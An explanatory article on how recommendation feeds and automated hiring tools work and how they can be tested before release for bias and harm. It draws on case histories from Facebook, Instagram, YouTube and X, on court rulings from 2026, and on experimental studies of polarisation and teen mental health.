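# Testing recommendation and automated hiring systems for bias and harm before release

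## What do recommendation and hiring systems do, and what counts as testing them before release?

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos, accounts, products or adverts that each user of an online service sees. A screening tool is software that scores, ranks, advances or rejects people who apply for a job. The two come from different industries and fall under different laws, but both prioritise some items from a set too large for anyone to read in full.

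A large platform can have billions of items to rank (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, *Better Feeds*, 2025). Employers have fewer applications to rank, but the number is growing. Jobscan, a company that sells résumé software to job seekers, cites industry figures of 115 applications per job in 2022 and 244 in 2025. Rank matters because people stop reading before they reach the end, and recruiters with hundreds of applications presumably do the same. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds (cited in Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

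A flaw in how a system ranks applicants or videos can keep a qualified person out of work, or show a 14-year-old the same kind of video every evening, without anyone having chosen that outcome. Pre-release testing aims to catch such flaws early. It includes any test run before a system, or a change to it, reaches all the people it will affect. How a system is built determines what there is to test.

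### One post on its way to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best example because it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The notes X (2026) released with the code describe the steps.

When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers: a retrieval model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account. What remains goes to the ranking model, which estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, mute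 its author, report it, and so on. The system then boils those estimates down to one number per post:

score = Σ (wᵢ × Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the predicted probability that the user takes action i on the post, and wᵢ is the weight that people at the company choose for that action. Social Media Today lists some of the published weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for reporting it. The system ranks the posts by score, keeps the top ones, and then filters out spam, gore and similar content. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walk-through of the code, the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring, and shows the user 35.

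As JOPR explains, the weights multiply the probabilities predicted for one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. Some people divided the report weight of −234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the total.

Here are three invented posts competing for one user's attention, with the actions cut down to three for simplicity:

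| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A recipe | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| A political insult | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0005 | 0.29 | −0.03 |

With the published reply weight of 5, the insult ranks first because the user is fairly likely to reply to it, though they probably won't like it. With a reply weight of 1, the insult drops to last, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same.

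X has made a change of roughly this sort. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been causing people to see more of what angered them, and that X had therefore raised the reply weight for friends' posts (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Bier called this a "15x boost". On JOPR's reading of the code, X adds 15 to the base weight of 5 when two accounts follow each other, a fourfold rise. Even at a weight of 20, the friend's photo in the table would score 0.35 and rank above the insult. Bier also said the change had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, but did not explain how X had measured that.

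YouTube's main target, by contrast, is how long a user will watch, according to Narayanan's essay. Other systems have no visible sum, because engineers assign a value to each type of past behaviour and train a neural network to predict the total, as Moehring and colleagues describe. The weights are then harder to find, but somebody still chose them. A ranking model can predict every click correctly and still produce a bad feed if the weights reward the wrong clicks, so testing the accuracy of its predictions will not reveal the problem.

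### One application on its way to a recruiter

Hiring software is more varied. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) mentions CV filtering, suitability scoring, online assessments and behavioural analysis. The basic steps are easiest to see in CV filtering.

Suppose someone applies for a job as a payroll clerk. Parsing software turns the résumé into fields such as job titles, employers, dates and skills. Cadient Talent's *Automated Candidate Screening*, a vendor's guide, calls this data extraction rather than decision-making. But a parser that misreads a two-column layout and omits a past job has already harmed the applicant. Fixed rules may screen the application before or after parsing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes yes-or-no questions about the right to work in the UK or a required qualification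 in *Key findings: how are employers automating their recruitment processes*. A model then scores the application against the job's requirements, and the software ranks the applicants so that the recruiter can start at the top. If the employer has set a cutoff, an application below it goes no further.

The ICO does not count the outcome of a yes-or-no question as a "decision", because a static rule does not evaluate anything. That may be right as data protection law, but a tester should still include these questions, since requiring a driving licence can exclude more of one group than another.

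The scoring step has changed the most. In the older method, a developer collects records of past applicants, marks which ones the employer hired or rated highly, and fits a model to find the features associated with those outcomes. A new applicant's score then roughly measures how closely the applicant resembles people who succeeded before. Today a vendor can instead give a language model the job description and the résumé and ask it to rate the match. This requires no hiring records from the employer. The score now depends on the wording of the instruction and on whatever associations the model learned from its training text.

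Language models can also assist with hiring without scoring applicants. The University of Michigan's *Resume Screening* guidance allows them to summarise résumés, match experience to required qualifications and flag possible gaps, while people make the decisions. This is more cautious, but a summary that omits a relevant job can lead to rejection, much as a low score can.

The person who reviews an automated hiring system's output may contribute little to the decision. The ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to its report *Recruitment rewired*. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions made "without meaningful human involvement". The employers volunteered, so they are not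 a random sample, though firms willing to invite a regulator in are probably more careful than others. Even a careful recruiter cannot help applicants below the system's cutoff if they read only the applications above it.

### What a test can look for

People use "bias testing" for several different exercises, and a system can pass one while failing another.

One test checks whether a tool treats like cases alike. The tester submits the same résumé twice, changing only the name, and checks whether the score changes. Another test compares the share of female applicants the tool advances with the share of male applicants. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, flags any group whose rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. A tool can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a tool that ignores names but marks down any break in employment will pass the name test. If more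 women than men have taken time out to raise children, it will still advance a smaller share of women. A tool that marks down female names may advance equal shares of both sexes if the women who apply are better qualified.

Neither exercise would catch a feed that promotes self-harm videos to teenagers. Such a feed might treat every teenager alike and show boys and girls equal amounts, but still harm them by showing the videos at all. *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026) sorts harms to minors into exposure to material they did not seek, escalation towards more extreme material, and compulsive use. Reviewing posts one at a time will not find compulsive use, because it need not involve any objectionable posts.

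Testing for harm is also harder than testing for discrimination because somebody has to decide in advance what to measure and in whom, whereas a discrimination test already compares one group with another. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, points out in *Recommender systems and algorithms* that content promoting self-harm is likely to be more dangerous for someone who is already mentally unwell. An average over all users could look fine even if a small group got much worse.

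### How bias gets in

Past hiring decisions are the most obvious source of bias. If recruiters passed over good applicants from some group, the records mark those applicants as unsuitable, and a model fitted to the records will reproduce the bias. The model will also look accurate when tested on more of the same records, because they have the same bias as the training data.

Recommendation systems train on users' responses, but users can respond only to what the system has already shown them. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) worry that this feedback loop may lead people into ever narrower ranges of content. They cite a theoretical analysis from Google DeepMind in which this happens. Theory alone can't establish whether, or how often, it happens on real platforms.

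A second source of bias is information that stands in for a protected trait. Deleting the "sex" field from an application removes very little information about the applicant's sex if the résumé still mentions a women's college, a netball team and a year of maternity leave. A language model can also infer sex from a first name or a pronoun. Similarly, a platform that recommends content may have no record that a user is 14 or depressed, but still have much of that information in the user's viewing times.

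These systems usually predict something easy to record, which may differ from what people want. In hiring, it is easy to record who got hired but not who would do the job well. Validity is the match between a tool's scores and what the job requires, and a tool can treat all groups the same while having very little validity. Feeds usually predict engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. As Narayanan explains, a platform may care about revenue or whether people come back next year, but it can't connect those goals to the choice of one post at one moment. Engagement gives feedback on every post, but optimising for it can go badly wrong. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, when it switched to watch time because misleading and sexualised thumbnails had become ubiquitous.

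Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Replies seem to be a large part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, 404 Media reports, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the ranking appeared to give those replies extra influence. The study was observational, and it does not describe the feed of late 2026 because X has since changed its weights. In a separate experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants reordered their feeds by values they had picked, and the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order. This doesn't show which of the two feeds people would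 prefer.

### When testing can happen, and who can do it

A test can come at several points in a system's life, and different people are in a position to run it at each.

| Stage | Recommendation system | Screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | The platform runs the new model on logged activity | The vendor or the employer runs the tool on past applications |
| Simulation | The platform lets automated accounts browse a copy of the service | The vendor, the employer or an outside auditor submits invented résumés |
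| A small share of people | The platform gives the change to a random few per cent of users (an A/B test) | The employer tries the tool on one vacancy, or records scores without acting on them |
| Full release | The platform monitors the results; outside researchers run scripted accounts and surveys | The employer tracks who advances; an auditor analyses whatever records the company hands over |
| Each later update | The platform repeats the earlier stages | The vendor retests after changing the model, the employer after changing the settings |

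The platform appears most often in the table's entries on feeds. Knott and colleagues reviewed the available ways of studying a recommendation system's effects and concluded that the best ones are available only inside the companies. Publishing code gives outsiders limited help. X's May 2026 release includes a miniature ranking model that anyone can run, but running it won't show what the full-sized model does with real people's histories.

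A feed has no single release date. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that Instagram runs over 1,000 models at once and has gone from a few model launches a week to more than ten, or over 500 a year. The launch checks it describes cover computing capacity, and the health checks cover the accuracy of predictions. The article is about infrastructure, so the fact that it doesn't discuss harm doesn't mean that Meta never tests for it. It does give some idea of how Meta judges models, since it says that doubling a model's computing cost might be worthwhile if that raised time spent on the app by 1%.

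Weights also change. Twitter updated its published weights soon after first releasing them in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Even with no launch and no new weights, the feed changes every day as users post and build up new histories. This is why Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content*, a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, advise services to treat evaluation as ongoing. The workable meaning of "before release" is then "before each change reaches everybody". Under this definition, an A/B test on 1% of a service's billion users counts as a pre-release test, even though it releases the change to ten million people.

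Screening tools are hard to test before release because each customer gets a somewhat different product. The vendor builds the model, but the employer writes the job requirements, picks the yes-or-no questions and sets the cutoff, and each vacancy draws its own mix of applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. Fifty of each score above 60, and 20 of the men and 10 of the women score above 80. A vendor that tests the tool with a cutoff of 60 will find that it advances men and women at the same rate, but an employer who uses the same model with a cutoff of 80 will advance men at twice the rate of women.

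The vendor therefore can't finish testing before the sale, and the employer may not know that more testing is needed. The vendor has the model but often lacks the applicants' data. The employer has its applicants' data and later learns how the people it hired performed, but usually can't inspect the model. An outside auditor starts with neither the model nor the data and depends on the vendor or the employer for access.

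## What harm have recommendation systems caused, and how strong is the evidence?

Outsiders know about most of the harms below because an employee leaked documents or a court made a company hand them over. These documents are good evidence of what a company measured and when, but weaker evidence that its ranking caused harm. People may be harmed after seeing vile content on a platform, but to blame the ranking, one has to show that a different ranking would have harmed fewer people. The cases differ a lot in how close anyone has come to showing this.

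### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", its term for conversations between friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described how Facebook scored posts in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Wall Street Journal, 2021), using documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company. A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30.

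Under those weights, a post that starts an argument scores far higher than one that people enjoy without responding. Facebook's data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. By April 2019, the company's researchers had heard complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

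In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting health and civic posts that were likely to travel through long chains of reshares, after tests in which removing the boost reduced false content. Staff wanted to remove it everywhere. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote after a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg that the company wouldn't do so if there was "a material tradeoff" with its engagement measure.

The best causal evidence comes from Facebook, which compared rankings that did and did not count the angry reaction. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Washington Post, 2021) that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook gradually lowered the reaction's weight, reaching zero in September 2020. Users then saw less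 misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, quote an internal complaint from the period when an angry reaction counted four times as much as a like. Its author pointed out that Zuckerberg had described the angry reaction as a reasonable way to show dislike of a post.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit anything a company optimises, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. The company also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is true, but it only rebuts the claim that Facebook created those divisions, and the documents don't support a claim that broad. They are evidence that Facebook's formula rewarded hostile posts and that politicians believed they had noticed this, but they don't measure how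 much nastier Polish politics became.

An ordinary A/B test could have caught the extra misinformation if Facebook had counted it alongside the comments. It would probably have missed the nastier posts by politicians in Poland. Politicians write for the whole platform, so users in the control group would have seen those posts too, and the two groups would have looked much the same.

### Facebook in Myanmar

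In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. For years beforehand, soldiers, nationalist monks and ordinary users had abused the Rohingya on Facebook, the main way most people in Myanmar used the internet.

Activists in Myanmar had repeatedly warned Facebook about hate speech. Steve Stecklow reported in *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (Reuters, 2018) that the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts in early 2015. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" in 2018. That November, Facebook published a human rights assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and its product policy manager, Alex Warofka, conceded that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform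 to incite violence.

There is little doubt that Facebook failed to moderate, but it is harder to say how much its ranking contributed. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that Facebook's systems actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Its evidence includes an internal document about a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk. More than 70% of the views came from people who had been watching something else when Facebook offered them the video next. This is direct evidence that recommendations spread hate in Myanmar, but the document was written after Facebook had banned Wirathu, and therefore after the massacres. Other internal research that critics often cite comes from other countries. In 2016, for example, a Facebook researcher studying German political groups found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups.

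The UN mission on Myanmar wanted an independent inquiry into how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Meta told Amnesty that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's army accountable and that local civil society guided its safety work in the country. Neither statement addresses what Facebook's ranking did in 2017.

In February 2019 a Facebook researcher ran a simple test of the company's recommendations by setting up an account for an invented user in Kerala, India, and following every recommendation to join groups, watch videos and explore pages. After three weeks the researcher had seen more images of dead people than in their whole life before. Facebook could have run the same test in Burmese years earlier, but it would have needed someone who could read Burmese to review the results.

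### Instagram and Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her suggestions for more posts about depression.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded in September 2022 that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He found that the platforms' algorithms had led to binges of such material and had selected some of it without her asking for it. He thought the material probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

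After hearing live evidence from both companies, the coroner officially found that recommendations played a part in one child's death. An inquest establishes who died, and when, where and how. It can't award damages, and this one made no finding of liability. The coroner also didn't compare Instagram's ranking with another one. Molly found or chose many of the 2,100 posts herself, and it's impossible to know what she would have seen in a feed that didn't learn from her choices.

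At the inquest into Molly Russell's death, Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing policy, apologised for posts that had broken Instagram's rules. She defended other posts, saying that people were expressing their feelings. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it. Their testimony does not show whether engineers in 2017 knew what the system was recommending to depressed teenagers.

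A tester could have found out what Molly Russell would be shown by using a scripted account that claimed to be 14 and lingered on sad posts. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity her family set up, ran a similar test in 2025 with an account posing as a 15-year-old girl. After the account had engaged with posts about suicide and self-harm, the charity judged that 97% of the videos Instagram Reels recommended to it were harmful. Meta rejected the conclusions and called the method limited. The figure doesn't describe what girls in general are shown, but girls who have already sought out such posts are the relevant group here.

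### Instagram's account recommendations

Instagram recommends people as well as posts. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which ended the state's case against Meta, describes a test that Meta's staff ran in June 2019. When a user followed accounts belonging to minors, Instagram recommended similar accounts and put photos of teenagers on the user's Explore page. The staff also found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teens.

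That number should be compared with a baseline, since Instagram recommends some teenagers to everyone. Bloomberg reported on what appears to be the same document in 2025, after the Federal Trade Commission used it in an antitrust trial. In that version, minors made up 27% of the accounts recommended to groomers and 7% of those recommended to adults in general. The system was matching groomers with their interests, as it does for other users. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the New Mexico jury that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including an interest in little girls.

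The later figures come from plaintiffs in a group of federal lawsuits, who cite internal documents that Meta had to disclose. Chapman and Steinberg collected them:

- In a single day in 2022, the "Accounts You May Follow" feature recommended to minors 1.4 million adult accounts that Meta suspected of inappropriate interactions with children.
- In three months of 2023, the feature recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors, and 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request.
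- In 2023, staff knew that Facebook's "People You May Know" was recommending minors to potentially suspicious adults and the reverse. Meta had announced in 2022 that it would leave minors out of those recommendations.

Chapman and Steinberg take the second item to mean that minors sent nearly half a million requests to groomers. The numbers don't establish this, because the 22% is a share of recommendations, not of minors, and one minor may have received several. The true total could be much higher. "Groomer" here means an account that Meta's systems or staff had put in that category, not a person convicted in court.

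Meta acknowledges in its public risk reports that these features could connect "bad actors" to minors. It says it uses specialised tools to find suspicious accounts, and lets users block people or dismiss recommendations. The judge in New Mexico accepted that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the litigation, but he concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents were the most significant cause of harm in sextortion, grooming and similar abuse.

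Of the four cases, this is the easiest to blame on the recommendations. If Instagram doesn't recommend a suspected groomer to a child, that recommendation can't lead to a follow request. It remains unclear how many of the requests ended in abuse, and how many of these adults would have found children by searching. Meta ran the right test in 2019 and could have repeated it before releasing each new version of the feature, using accounts it had already banned for grooming and counting how many children appeared in the results.

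### What the juries of March 2026 decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, Fortune (2026) reported. It found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who says she became addicted to social media in childhood and that it worsened her mental health. It also found that the companies had failed to warn of the danger. Ten of the 12 jurors consistently sided with her, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), and the law required only nine. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility.

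The verdict is limited evidence about the harm caused by ranking. The plaintiff argued that the platforms' design features were addictive, and infinite scroll and autoplay can keep a child on an app whatever order the posts come in. The jury's answers covered the platforms' design or operation as a whole, so they don't show how much of the harm came from recommendations. The verdict also concerns only one person. It is a test case for thousands of similar claims, but another jury could hear different facts about another child and decide the other way.

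Google called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reported that in June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. She rejected the companies' arguments based on the First Amendment and Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to So's *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (2026).

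The New Mexico jury decided a different question a day before the Los Angeles verdict. It found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices that took advantage of children's inexperience, Fortune (2026) reported. The state's lawyers argued that Instagram's recommendation algorithm had exposed young users to harm, according to MLex. But the jury was deciding consumer protection claims, and the evidence focused on whether Meta had been honest about the risks.

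The $375 million penalty is for 75,000 violations, at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. The judge told jurors to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The total could therefore include teenagers who were not harmed. Meta said that it works hard to keep people safe and would appeal.

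The same judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then heard a second phase without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment. His ruling covers recommendations in much more detail than either verdict. He found that they can create harmful feedback loops and draw users down "rabbit holes", and he barred Meta from recommending minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected with. But he refused to order any change to the algorithms that choose content, because he considered the state's proposals vague and thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He also worried about putting Meta at a disadvantage, since competitors that used similar features were not parties to the case.

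Four states opened a federal trial against Meta in California on 18 August, where Meta again argued that it works to keep children safe. The trial ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 47 states for about $17 billion (Ortutay and Chan (2026), *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A trial of Tennessee's claims had begun in July (The Star (2026), *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*). Meta settled the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection on 30 October, and Snap, the last defendant, settled days later, two days before opening statements (Kitson (2026), *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). Companies settle for many reasons, so these deals do not establish what ranking does. Thousands of lawsuits remain. In October, another New Mexico ruling ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over its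 statements about data privacy, not its treatment of children.

### Do YouTube's recommendations radicalise people?

Courts decide cases about particular people and companies, so researchers have to study whether ranking changes people in general. Their most famous question is whether YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extremists.

Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023) reports that 0.6% of the participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most of those viewers already scored high on measures of racial or gender resentment, and they often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for such videos.

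Observing what people watch can't separate their tastes from the system's influence. Homa Hosseinmardi, Amir Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024). They had pairs of bots replay the histories of nearly 88,000 real users. Partway through, one bot went on copying the person while the other followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the people did, so users' own choices led to more partisan viewing than the recommendations would have. The gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos.

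A third group, Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues, tested the effect on opinions in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025). They built a copy of YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. The slant changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Each person was exposed for only one sitting, so the study doesn't rule out effects from longer exposure.

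Some evidence suggests less harm. Muhammad Haroon, Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 scripted accounts for *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations*. Recommendations from conspiracy, "alt-right" and similar channels never exceeded 2.5% of the total, but 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

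These studies all cover YouTube from about 2020 onwards. In 2019 the company began to recommend less of what it calls borderline content, and it reported that Americans' watch time on such videos from recommendations fell by 70%. If that figure is right, YouTube had previously been recommending a good deal of this content. The studies are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recent recommendations radicalise many people, but they can't show whether its recommendations did so in 2016.

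### What happens when researchers change the feed?

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe one in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* They gave a random subset of 23,391 consenting Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

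People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation over issues, hostility to the other party or political knowledge. In a companion experiment, *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle and colleagues cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

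Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the results added to research showing little evidence that its platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarisation. That is fair, but limited, because the chronological feed used for comparison can also cause harm. It showed users less incivility but more dubious sources, and the two effects may have offset each other. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues also pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the "usual" ranking in the experiment was probably less harmful than normal.

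*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter (now X) ranked highest for each of 806 users in February 2023 with those a chronological feed would have shown them. Of the political posts the ranking chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer these posts to the chronological ones.

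*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), by Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues, tested whether seeing hostile political posts on X changes how people feel about the other party, using a method that didn't need X's permission. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the US population.

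The two studies together don't establish that X's ranking makes Americans 2 points more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues deliberately changed people's exposure to hostile posts, and X's use of ranking instead of a chronological feed may change that exposure by less. They also measured the effect after ten days, and it might fade.

For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Hostility between parties didn't change. Users who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift.

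A plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. If this is right, it weakens a common reading of the 2020 experiments. Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years and found no change in their attitudes. This measures the effect of removing the algorithm, which may be much smaller than the effect of introducing it.

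X has moved closer to its critics' view. In August 2026, its former head of product admitted that users' angry replies had led X to show them more of what angered them.

### Do feeds make people unwell?

The evidence on mental health is more contested, and very little of it isolates the effect of ranking. The boldest estimates come from the New Mexico trial. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's students, reviewed the medical literature, and testified that 26% of the young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media.

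Such a number is called an attributable fraction. A common formula for it is

AF = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the share of people exposed and R is how many times more common the symptom is among them than among everyone else. Suppose 60% of teenagers are heavy users, and symptoms are 1.6 times as common in that group. Then p(R − 1) is 0.36, and the fraction is 0.36 / 1.36, or 26%. (These inputs are invented, not Ward's.)

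The formula gives the same answer whatever the reason for the difference. If some teenagers spend hours on their phones because they are already unhappy, it will still count their unhappiness as an effect of the phone. Ward adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. Meta's experts testified that the science doesn't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. A judge has to decide which side is more likely to be right, and can't wait for a better study. But even Ward's figures attribute the harm to social media in general, which includes TikTok and Snapchat, and features other than ranking.

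Experiments avoid the problem of whether social media use or poor mental health came first, and the effects they find are small. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook improved by 0.06 of a standard deviation on a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression, compared with a control group that left for only one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04. A standard deviation is the typical spread between people, so these improvements are slight. The participants were adults who gave up the whole app, so the study doesn't show how a better ranking would affect a 14-year-old.

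### How severe harm can hide in a small average

None of this contradicts the coroner's finding about Molly Russell. An average effect is the share of people affected multiplied by the average size of the effect on them. If a feed harms one teenager in a thousand by one standard deviation, which is a serious decline, the average effect is a decline of 0.001 standard deviations.

An experiment can't see a change that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d standard deviations at the usual level of significance, a simple experiment needs about 15.7/d² people in each of its two groups. Here is what this means for three imaginary feeds:

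| Who the feed harms | Size of harm to them | Average effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.04 | 0.04 | 9,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 15.7 million |

An experiment the size of the 2020 one on Facebook would have a good chance of detecting the harm from the first feed but would almost certainly miss the harm from the third. In a country with 10 million teenagers, the third feed would seriously harm 10,000 of them. But if a tester could recruit only from the teenagers at risk, the effect would be a full standard deviation, and 16 people in each group would be enough to detect it.

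Real feeds seem to concentrate harmful material on some people. Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in October 2025 on an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the content they saw was classed by Meta's researchers as close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers noted that they hadn't shown that the posts caused the bad feelings, since unhappy teenagers may seek such posts out. Meta said the study reflected its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that it had since halved the age-restricted content it shows to teenagers.

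The feedback loop described in the previous section can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. A girl who worries about her weight lingers on a diet video and gets more of them, while someone without that worry scrolls past and sees fewer. The same update improves one feed and worsens the other, so a comparison of averages may show no change.

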